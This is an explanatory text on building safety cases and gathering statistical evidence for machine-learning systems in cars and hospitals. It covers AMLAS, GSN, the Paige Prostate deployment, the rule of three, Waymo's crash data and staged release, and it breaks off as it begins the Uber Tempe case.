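Each hazard leads to a safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements from how many stop signs a careful human driver would miss, how many signs the car will meet and how far away it has to start braking. The detector must recognise any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. False reports of a sign must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

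These numbers are less strict than they look. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of just under 1% would produce a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision program has to wait until several frames agree. A detector can also reach the 95% figure while missing the same sign every time. Suppose it recognises 19 signs in every frame but never the twentieth, because a branch covers half of it. Averaged over all frames, it scores about 95%, yet the car drives straight through one junction in twenty. The developer should therefore apply the requirement to each sign separately.

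A safety case for a whole car can run to hundreds of pages, and readers lose track of which test supports which claim. Engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims sit in rectangles and branch downwards until each branch ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a claim divides into smaller ones. Other shapes hold the context and assumptions, and a small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. In words, a fragment for the stop-sign detector might read:

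- Top claim: the detector meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive.
- Context: a description of those roads, the model of camera, and the three requirements.
- Assumption: the engineers who analysed the whole car set the right requirements.
- Strategy: argue separately about missed signs, phantom signs and misplaced signs.
- Sub-claim 1: the detector recognises each stop sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres. Evidence: results on images that the developers had never seen.
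- Sub-claim 2: the detector reports phantom signs in fewer than 1% of frames. Evidence: results on video of roads without stop signs.
- Sub-claim 3: the detector places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Evidence: none yet, so this claim carries a diamond.

The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. Lee and colleagues describe the argument in CAE as a rule that connects a claim to what people already know or assume.

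In CAE, the strategy in the fragment would become an argument such as "a detector that misses few signs, reports few that aren't there and locates signs correctly gives the car the information it needs to stop". A critic could then object, for example, that the argument leaves out how long the network takes to process a frame. GSN has a symbol for this kind of justification, but a hurried author can still split a claim into three without explaining why the three are enough.

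### AMLAS, stage by stage

Writing every argument from scratch is slow, so York's researchers publish patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks to fill in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides one pattern for each of six stages and describes the work needed to fill in the blanks. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component and takes the whole system's safety requirements as given.

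| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the stated setting | Descriptions of the system and setting, plus everything from the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture what the system requirements intended | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | A report justifying the data requirements, and checks that the data meet them |
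| 4. Training | The developers built the model in a suitable way | A log of decisions, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development | Independent tests and sometimes mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Hardware checks, integration tests and a record of assumptions to monitor |

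At the scoping stage, developers state what the component must do without mentioning neural networks or test scores. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that, 50 metres from a crossing, must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. A backup sensor or a human overseer can reduce what the component has to achieve, but developers should allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

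The requirements stage turns this into something developers can measure. For the crossing, the box the network draws may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are real and how well its boxes fit. The score can hide a weakness in any of the three, so developers must also show that a model scoring 0.90 satisfies each of the original requirements. The model must maintain its score at set levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

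Those six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. At the data stage, developers need pictures of every combination that could occur. They check that the data are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. In the worked example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not use. It also has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. These fill the gap in the data, but the argument now depends on whether synthetic rain causes the same errors in the network as real rain.

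During training, developers log each choice of model and method with their reasons. The sepsis system that Habli and colleagues describe shows how a hazard can shape this stage. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor can harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, whereas doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises:

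*penalty* = λ × max(|*change in dose*| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows with the size of the change above that, with λ setting its weight. The researchers also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, large changes fell to 8% of cases, but the model still recommended them more than twice as often as doctors had made them. A safety case would have to justify that difference or add another control, such as an alarm.

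For verification, testers who are independent of the developers use images the developers have not seen, including many hard but realistic cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog at dusk. Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that fog below a certain density will not change the network's answer on any image in the test set. Such a proof depends on an accurate mathematical description of fog, and Paterson and colleagues say the technique cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

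The deployment stage deals with differences between the laboratory and the car. A car's computer is usually less powerful than the machines that trained the network, so engineers may store the network's numbers at lower precision. This can make the network less accurate, so they repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

Engineers have applied AMLAS to the sepsis system, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to a satellite that detects wildfires. These projects show that people can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to choose precise safety metrics or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. They designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, so it helps much less with a language model.

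### What the BIG argument adds

AMLAS relies on someone else having analysed the whole system correctly. York's separate guidance for that analysis, SACE, has eight stages and covers a system within its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. The BIG argument, from Habli and colleagues, combines AMLAS and SACE and places an ethical argument above them. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that developers weigh safety against values such as privacy and fairness, link ethical claims to technical ones, and build on established safety practice.

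At the top of the argument, the developer claims that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. No group may bear risk without benefiting, and the system must not entrench existing inequalities. A robotaxi company whose cars halved total injuries but hurt more pedestrians would have to defend that outcome explicitly. The issue might never come up in an AMLAS safety case, because each component could still meet its requirements.

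The system argument comes next, and it has to reflect how people really work. Habli and colleagues describe nurses who give drugs through a drip in intensive care. The rules require a written prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may start the drug on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would comply with the rules but could delay urgent treatment.

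The arguments about individual models sit below this, and a reader should be able to trace each hazard to a numerical requirement. One hazard of the wildfire satellite is that firefighters miss a fire. The system must therefore identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. Another hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist. The developers therefore limited false alarms to an average of 52 a month, the rate of an existing service.

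The technical layers of BIG use methods that engineers have already tried. The ethical layer is harder to complete. No test can show that a distribution of risk is fair, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. A regulator whose powers cover only safety may also be unable to act on the ethical claims. Habli and colleagues say the field urgently needs case studies of real systems.

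### Sorting claims, arguments and evidence

Two companies can both call their models "robust" and mean different things. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to produce a common vocabulary for AI safety cases. They classify claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and arguments as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. Their seven families of evidence include test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from real use. The categories overlap, and a safety case will normally use several.

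The types of argument are probably the most useful part for a reviewer, because each type fails in its own way. A hospital might argue that a program misses no more cancers than its doctors do. This comparative argument fails if nobody has measured how many cancers the doctors miss. The hospital might instead argue that the program works because its makers trained it on similar scans. A new scanner could undermine this causal argument.

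Lee and colleagues also provide templates and illustrate them with a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. But their taxonomy describes what people write in safety cases, and a common type of argument is not necessarily sound.

### Paige's prostate cancer system in UK hospitals

The ARTICULATE PRO project introduced Paige Prostate, a commercial AI system that helps pathologists read prostate biopsies, at three National Health Service (NHS) sites in England. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case based on one of these sites. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the system's cancer-detection module, but only as a check after the pathologist had reached a judgement. In Britain the module also had the marking required for use while the pathologist was still reading the slides.

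The team began by mapping the workflow. A clinician takes several tissue samples from the patient, and the laboratory slices, stains and scans them. For each slide, the detection module reports whether the tissue looks suspicious. If it does, the module marks the most suspicious spot and displays a map that fades out the tissue it classifies as harmless. A second module then estimates how aggressive the cancer is on a scale called the Gleason score. The pathologist sees these results only after clicking an "AI button", and makes the final diagnosis.

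The hospital did not want Paige to have access to patients' identities. Its software therefore removed them from the images and matched the results to patients afterwards.

To find hazards, the team used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software. Its five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. "Early" had no practical meaning here. The other four produced eight hazards.

| Hazard | Guide word | Probability | Severity | Risk |
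|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide with cancer reported as clear | Omission | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Clear slide reported as suspicious | Commission | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Cancer detected, but the marked spot is harmless | Incorrect | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Map shows only part of the cancer | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Map shows the cancer and harmless tissue too | Incorrect | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
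| Map shows only harmless tissue | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Incorrect | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result arrives late | Late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The severity ratings depend on what would happen to the patient. A late result is a serious fault to a software engineer, but the team rated it negligible because pathologists can read slides without AI. The probability ratings refer to the program's errors and don't account for the chance that a pathologist will catch them.

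The negligible rating for a misplaced spot is open to doubt. In an earlier study, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign after Paige marked a harmless spot on the slide. Paige had no map at the time. Jia and colleagues argue that the map now directs attention to the other suspicious areas, and that the error had not led to a missed cancer during the deployment so far. They accept that the rating would have to rise if pathologists searched the rest of the tissue less carefully.

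The team then wrote the argument in GSN. The top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying Paige in this hospital. The strategy is to argue over the hazards, which the team grouped into missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect results and delays, and then divided by cause. A missed cancer, for example, could come from an error by the neural network, for which the controls include the manufacturer's testing, training for pathologists and extra laboratory stains. It could also come from the software attaching a result to the wrong patient, for which the control is a unique link for each patient.

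Every claim at the bottom of the published diagram is marked with a diamond, the symbol for missing support, because local safety teams were to supply the evidence. Readers can therefore see in the diagram what the hospital has to establish but can't judge whether the controls work. Two of the seven authors had worked for Paige.

### Why approval did not settle the question

Regulators assess a product, but a hospital has to connect it to its other systems. The version that the American agency approved had no map, so the three hazards involving the map could not arise in it. Removing patients' identities created a new way to mix up results. The three sites connected Paige differently. One linked it to the laboratory's record system, another linked it to its specimen tracking, and the third uploaded a batch of images to the cloud each day. Such local differences are part of the reason English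 NHS standards require a safety case for health software.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the deployment exposed hazards that nobody could have identified during development, and they want regulators to add a second stage of approval for each setting. Their comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Paige's development records already listed incorrect grading or measurement of cancer as a general hazard, which the hospital team divided into four more specific ones. The risk from removing identities was a new cause of known hazards. These findings are a good reason for each hospital to do its own analysis, but they do not show that a regulator needs to repeat it.

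When Jia and colleagues wrote the safety case, they had no operating data to check their ratings against. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports such data from 1,613 cases at the three sites, 1,049 of which pathologists read with Paige's help. The pathologists first worked without AI, then recorded a diagnosis before seeing Paige's results, and in the last phase could consult Paige at any time. In the main second-read phase, 21 of 386 patients received a different diagnosis or grade after pathologists had seen the results and resolved disagreements, and five of those changes could have affected treatment.

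The safety case rated the probability of false alarms as low, which the team defined as rare or remote. In the main second-read phase, Paige raised a false alarm in 22 of 65 benign cases, and in the last phase it did so in 13 of 127. The team rated errors per slide, and that rate is lower because a case contains about nine slides. But pathologists diagnose patients, and the rate per patient determines how much extra checking they have to do.

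Paige's clear results were also less reliable than its users seem to have believed. Of 54 cases that it cleared in the second-read phase, 11 were not benign. Two were cancers, and nine had an ambiguous pattern that can indicate a higher risk of cancer. In the last phase, 6 of 120 cleared cases were not benign, all with the ambiguous pattern. The true numbers could be higher, because the researchers compared Paige with final diagnoses that pathologists had made with its help, so a cancer that both missed would not appear as an error. Yet the eight pathologists who answered a survey at the end of the study ranked support for a benign diagnosis as Paige's most useful function.

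In the trial, pathologists also made less use of one of the controls in the safety case. Jia and colleagues list extra laboratory stains (immunohistochemistry) as a safeguard against both missed cancers and false alarms. With Paige in full use, the share of cases in which pathologists ordered these stains fell from 39% to 24% at one site, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Browning and colleagues count this as a saving. They found no significant shift in the overall pattern of diagnoses, but they did not design the study to follow patients' long-term health.

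One pathologist noticed a tiny doubtful area and considered ordering the stain, but waited to see what Paige would report. Paige flagged the area, and the stain helped confirm cancer. If Paige had missed the area, the pathologist might never have ordered the stain, which the safety case counts as a safeguard against Paige's mistakes.

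## Working out how much testing is enough

A safety case that rates a failure as rare needs enough trials to support that rating, and rarer failures require more trials. The calculation is simplest for a system that has not failed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

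(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 3/n of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is 1%. The 95% means that a system that fails more than 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. If the system fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two failures it becomes 6.3.

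In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. The equivalent test for injuries requires only about 4 million miles without a reported injury, because injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles.

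In 2016 these distances looked unreachable, because Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to company figures in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But Waymo drives those miles with paying passengers, so they cannot be evidence for the decision to launch.

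Regulators such as California's set far smaller minimum mileages. A company that has driven 50,000 miles without a death has shown only that its death rate is below 3/50,000 per mile, or 6,000 per 100 million miles. That limit is about 5,500 times the human rate.

Such a minimum can still reveal faults that occur often. If a car brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles on average, it has a better than 99% chance of doing so at least once in 50,000 miles. For a fault that occurs once every 50,000 miles on average, the chance is 63%. The driving also tests the remote staff and the crash reporting. A regulator can reasonably use 50,000 miles to screen out immature systems, but that distance provides almost no evidence about deaths.

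### Using what the developer already knows

Bayesian inference can take into account what a developer learned before the test, which the rule of three leaves out. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But few engineers could justify a complete prior, and when a system has not yet failed, the answer depends heavily on the details they choose.

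Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference. In this method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which engineers are 90% confident, from simulation and checks on a simple backup system, that their car is 100 times less deadly than human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly that good and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than a human driver. The odds on the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The good car has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and the bad car has a 47% chance. Driving that far without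 a death therefore multiplies the odds by 99/47, or about 2.1, which brings them to 19 to 1.

The engineers therefore need 69 million clean miles instead of the 275 million given by the rule of three. If they had started with only 10% confidence, they would have needed 476 million.

The saving depends on starting with 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement, which is high before any road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how many earlier systems with similar evidence turned out to be that good, but there are few earlier systems to count for self-driving cars.

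The method also requires more driving after a death. Showing a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1.2 billion under a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. This is because, in the least favourable case, a good car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

### Letting one stage justify the next

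*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Developers can resolve their uncertainty about safety only by deploying the car at scale, but the uncertainty is too large to justify deploying it.

One option is to make a smaller claim. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) estimate the chance that a fleet will complete its next period of operation without an accident. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the driving software has no dangerous fault, and assumes nothing about how often a faulty version would cause an accident. Once the fleet has driven some distance without an accident, it has at least a 95% chance of driving another three times that distance without one.

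That 95% comes from the worst possible fault, which is rare enough to have had about a 60% chance of staying hidden so far but common enough to cause trouble in the next stage. Other faults pose less risk because a more frequent one would probably have appeared already and a rarer one will probably not appear in the next stage.

A company with 100,000 clean miles could therefore drive 300,000 more at a risk of at most 5%. If those were clean too, it would have 400,000 clean miles and could drive another 1.2 million. One clean year justifies three more if the fleet stays the same size, but only one more if the company adds cars at a steady rate from the start, because the larger fleet uses up the permitted miles sooner.

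A calculation by Strigini (2025) shows why the first stages of deployment should be small. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a model with no flying record then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is one of the unsafe 10%.

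It may be reasonable to be confident that an autonomous crane in a factory has no dangerous fault, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect that confidence for cars sold to the public. For these cars, they start from confidence in a low accident rate and use the same calculation as an approximation for a short test period. The method can help a company plan a pilot, but a few months without accidents would not prove that millions of cars will be safe.

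### When old miles stop counting

These calculations assume that the next mile will resemble the previous ones, but companies update their software and move into new cities. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistics.

Zhao and colleagues count miles driven before a change as partial evidence that the car is safe after it. Suppose the car with 69 million clean miles moves to a second city or receives new software. If the engineers were certain that the change made nothing worse, they would need no more miles. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% confident, they need about 170 million more, over twice the original 69 million. In the least favourable case, the car is nearly perfect in the first city and slightly worse than a human driver in the second, and no amount of driving in the first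 city can rule that out.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, found a similar discount for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. These are worst-case figures, so old evidence may be worth more, but the company would have to show why.

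Correlated errors also weaken the data. If 1,000 cars with identical software pass the same junction on the same afternoon, that is closer to one test repeated than to 1,000 different tests. Counting them as independent makes *n* too large and the bound of 3/*n* too low. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a rare failure can eventually help an assessor who doubts that the miles are independent, because as failure-free miles build up afterward, a low failure rate comes to explain the record better than correlation does.

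### Waymo's record against human drivers

The figure of 841 avoided injury crashes comes from Waymo's comparison, the largest published, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
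|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates. They gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and left out freeways, where Waymo has also had incidents. Because drivers never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers did not correct the other two benchmarks.

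Results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars had none in 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had none in 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of driving that far in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash.

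Critics point out that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was hurt in 14% of those crashes, compared with 44% of crashes with an occupied driverless car and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show how large the injury reduction would be if every car carried a passenger.

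The choice of outcome can also distort a comparison. In federal reports, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other party's was. Yet the automated vehicle is usually the one hit. Fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so tow-aways are a poor measure of how serious an automated vehicle's crashes are.

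Rear-end collisions show the smallest clear improvement. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, almost half of all its injury crashes, against 169 expected. In the more serious rear-end crashes across all companies, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found about 12 cases in which the automated car hit another vehicle for every 100 in which another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The paper found no sign that robotaxis brake too abruptly, but it tested this indirectly, by looking at how often the cars had already stopped when they were hit.

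Waymo's analysis uses crash reports that the company itself files, as federal rules require. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. It used the same federal reports but covered nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024 (Collision Repair Mag, *Autonomous Advancement*) and counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin (Carrier Management, 2026).

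The Austin sample was small. Waymo's newer data cover 21 million miles there and show 84% fewer injury crashes. The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies count different outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the 35% figure may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report.

Streetsblog USA also calls the human benchmark far too low. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with all local drivers measures the cars' effect on the streets as they are.

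Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has injured fewer people on these streets than average drivers would have. Waymo's own figures pool all software versions, because a single version would have too few crashes to analyse. The company relies on its safety case and separate tests to approve a new release.

### What makes a simulation credible

Simulation could in principle supply the missing miles. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. But applying the rule of three to simulated miles would bound the crash rate only in the simulation, and a hazard missing from the simulator will never cause a crash there, however many miles the software drives.

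*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software's response when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. Engineers draw the scenarios from human crashes, test drives and expert knowledge of the area. They build many of the simulations from sensor data recorded on a test track, so that the data includes realistic noise, and they use track tests to check the simulated results.

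The software must do at least as well as a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. Engineers apply this standard separately to each group of related scenarios, so good results with cars cannot offset bad ones with cyclists. They do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so they do not use the results to estimate an overall crash rate.

A developer who does want a crash rate needs those weights and a convincing model of how other people react. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model. They face the same problem when a test driver takes over. Waymo (2020) describes simulating what the car would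 have done if the driver had not intervened.

Salako and Muhammad also warn against records that count missed hazards and false alarms together. Even an assessor who tries to interpret such records cautiously can end up overconfident in the software.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but human crashes cannot include the mistakes that only a machine would make.

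A reviewer can ask for track tests that the developers did not use to tune the simulator, and for tolerances set in advance. For example, simulated braking might have to begin within a tenth of a second of real braking. The tests should include the conditions that matter most to the safety claim, because a simulator that matches the track on dry roads may be inaccurate on wet ones.

### Sample size for a missed diagnosis

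The same arithmetic determines the size of a medical study. Suppose a program checks head scans for bleeding in the brain, and a hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of bleeds. By the rule of three, the program has to catch 300 bleeds out of 300. Scans without a bleed can reveal false alarms but not misses, so if 2% of scans show a bleed, the hospital needs about 15,000 scans.

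Even a good program will often fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of bleeds, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300. Researchers can allow two misses if they increase the sample to about 630 bleeds, which raises that program's chance of passing to 39%. A small pilot can also miss rare mistakes. If an AI system that renews prescriptions, like the one in a Utah pilot, made no harmful mistakes in 250 renewals, its true rate of harmful mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%.

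A hospital could save time by testing the program on 300 known bleeds from its archive, but that sample would leave out the subtle bleeds that every doctor missed. The program might do well on the archive and badly on the patients who most need a second reader.

Correlation matters here too, because it reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the 300 bleeds include 30 from each of ten hospitals. Patients at one hospital share scanners and staff, so the program's errors there may be related. If the correlation within each hospital is 0.05, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. The 300 bleeds then count as about 122 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to roughly 2.5%. Adding 30 patients from an eleventh hospital would help more than adding 30 from the original ten.

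## Planning the stages of a release

Tests before release usually leave a lot of doubt about rare failures, so a developer has to limit how many people a hidden fault can reach while the evidence builds up. A release plan sets out what will widen at each stage. A hospital that wants to use a program for finding bleeds on head scans could widen its use in five ways:

| What widens | At first | Later |
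|---|---|---|
| Users | Two radiologists who helped to test the program | Every doctor on the night shift |
| Places | One scanner | All the hospitals in the region |
| Conditions | Adults with a head injury | Children, and patients who have had brain surgery |
| Autonomy | The program suggests which scan to read first | The program reports clear scans by itself |
| Share of cases reviewed | All | One in ten |

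Widening one of these at a time is safest. If the hospital adds children and stops checking clear scans in the same month, and missed bleeds then rise, nobody will know which change to reverse. Few organisations have the patience to do this for every small change, but they can at least avoid adding new kinds of patient while giving the program more autonomy, because greater autonomy removes the person who would have noticed a problem with the new patients.

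### What each gate needs

A gate between stages offers little protection if the people running the release can choose its criteria after seeing the results. They should decide in advance what they will measure, how many cases they need, what would make them stop, who makes the decision, and how to roll back the release.

The measures should include harm and near misses as well as how often people agree with the system, because an agreement rate counts a minor disagreement about wording the same as a missed bleed.

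Requiring a minimum number of cases at each stage makes a program less likely to advance by luck. Suppose a program may advance once doctors have agreed with at least 95% of its results, and its true agreement rate is 93%. It has a 29% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, but only about a 10% chance over 300. The chance is higher if the developer can check the figure every week and advance the first time it reaches 95%.

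A stopping rule sets the number of errors that will pause the release. Suppose the hospital will accept one serious error in 1,000 cases and plans a stage of 1,000 cases.

| Pause at | Chance of pausing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of pausing if it is 5 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first serious error | 63% | 99% |
| The third | 8% | 88% |
| The fourth | 2% | 74% |

Pausing at the first error will often interrupt an acceptable program. That may still be the right rule if an error can kill someone and a pause adds only a few days of work. For less serious errors, pausing at the third is a better rule.

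Anyone who uses the system should be able to pause it, but moving to the next stage should need approval from someone who does not gain from the launch. That person may work for the hospital or for a regulator. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing cars with and without a driver on board.

An organization can roll back an AI system only while it can still do the work the old way. A hospital that has let its night radiologists go, for example, cannot quickly return to full review. The rollback should also start automatically once errors reach the limit, as automatic controls halt a trading system, because a committee may take weeks to meet.

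### Shadow mode and silent trials

Shadow mode is the easiest way to find out whether a system works on current inputs. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a silent trial of a program that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. On the original test data, the program ranked an infant with an obstruction above one without an obstruction 90% of the time. In the silent trial it did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

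The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the program scored between 85% and 91% on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The fault did not worsen any child's care, because the doctors never saw the predictions.

A silent trial cannot show how doctors will act on the results, such as whether they will ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one. It can also make a correct prediction about the future look wrong. If the program predicts sepsis and a doctor who hasn't seen the prediction gives antibiotics in time, the patient recovers and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

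Shadow testing has a related problem in cars. If the software would have braked but the human driver carries on, the software is soon responding to a scene that its own driving would not have produced. Shadow driving is therefore good evidence of what the software detects but weaker evidence of how it drives.

The research team also needs a plan for scans where the silent program flags a bleed that the doctor missed. If someone reviews these cases and warns the doctor, the trial is no longer completely silent, but few ethics committees would accept leaving a patient untreated to protect the data.

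### Supervised use and DECIDE-AI

In supervised use, people see the system's output and decide whether to act on it. This is the first stage that can show how the system and its users work together, but it usually involves too few patients to show whether their health improves.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a guideline for reporting studies of this stage in medicine. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users as well as the patients, how much training the users had, how often they agreed with the system, and whether they got better at using it with practice. They should also report errors and any changes they made to the system during the study.

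Developers often adjust a system during its first weeks with real users. If they change it halfway through a 200-patient study, the version that goes on to the next stage has been tested on only 100 patients.

DECIDE-AI covers what studies should report, but it doesn't set standards that a system must meet. A study could follow every item and still describe a dangerous system, though readers would be more likely to notice the danger.

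### The Uber test car in Tempe

Supervision can also create a hazard, because engineers may leave out other protections if they assume a person is watching. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

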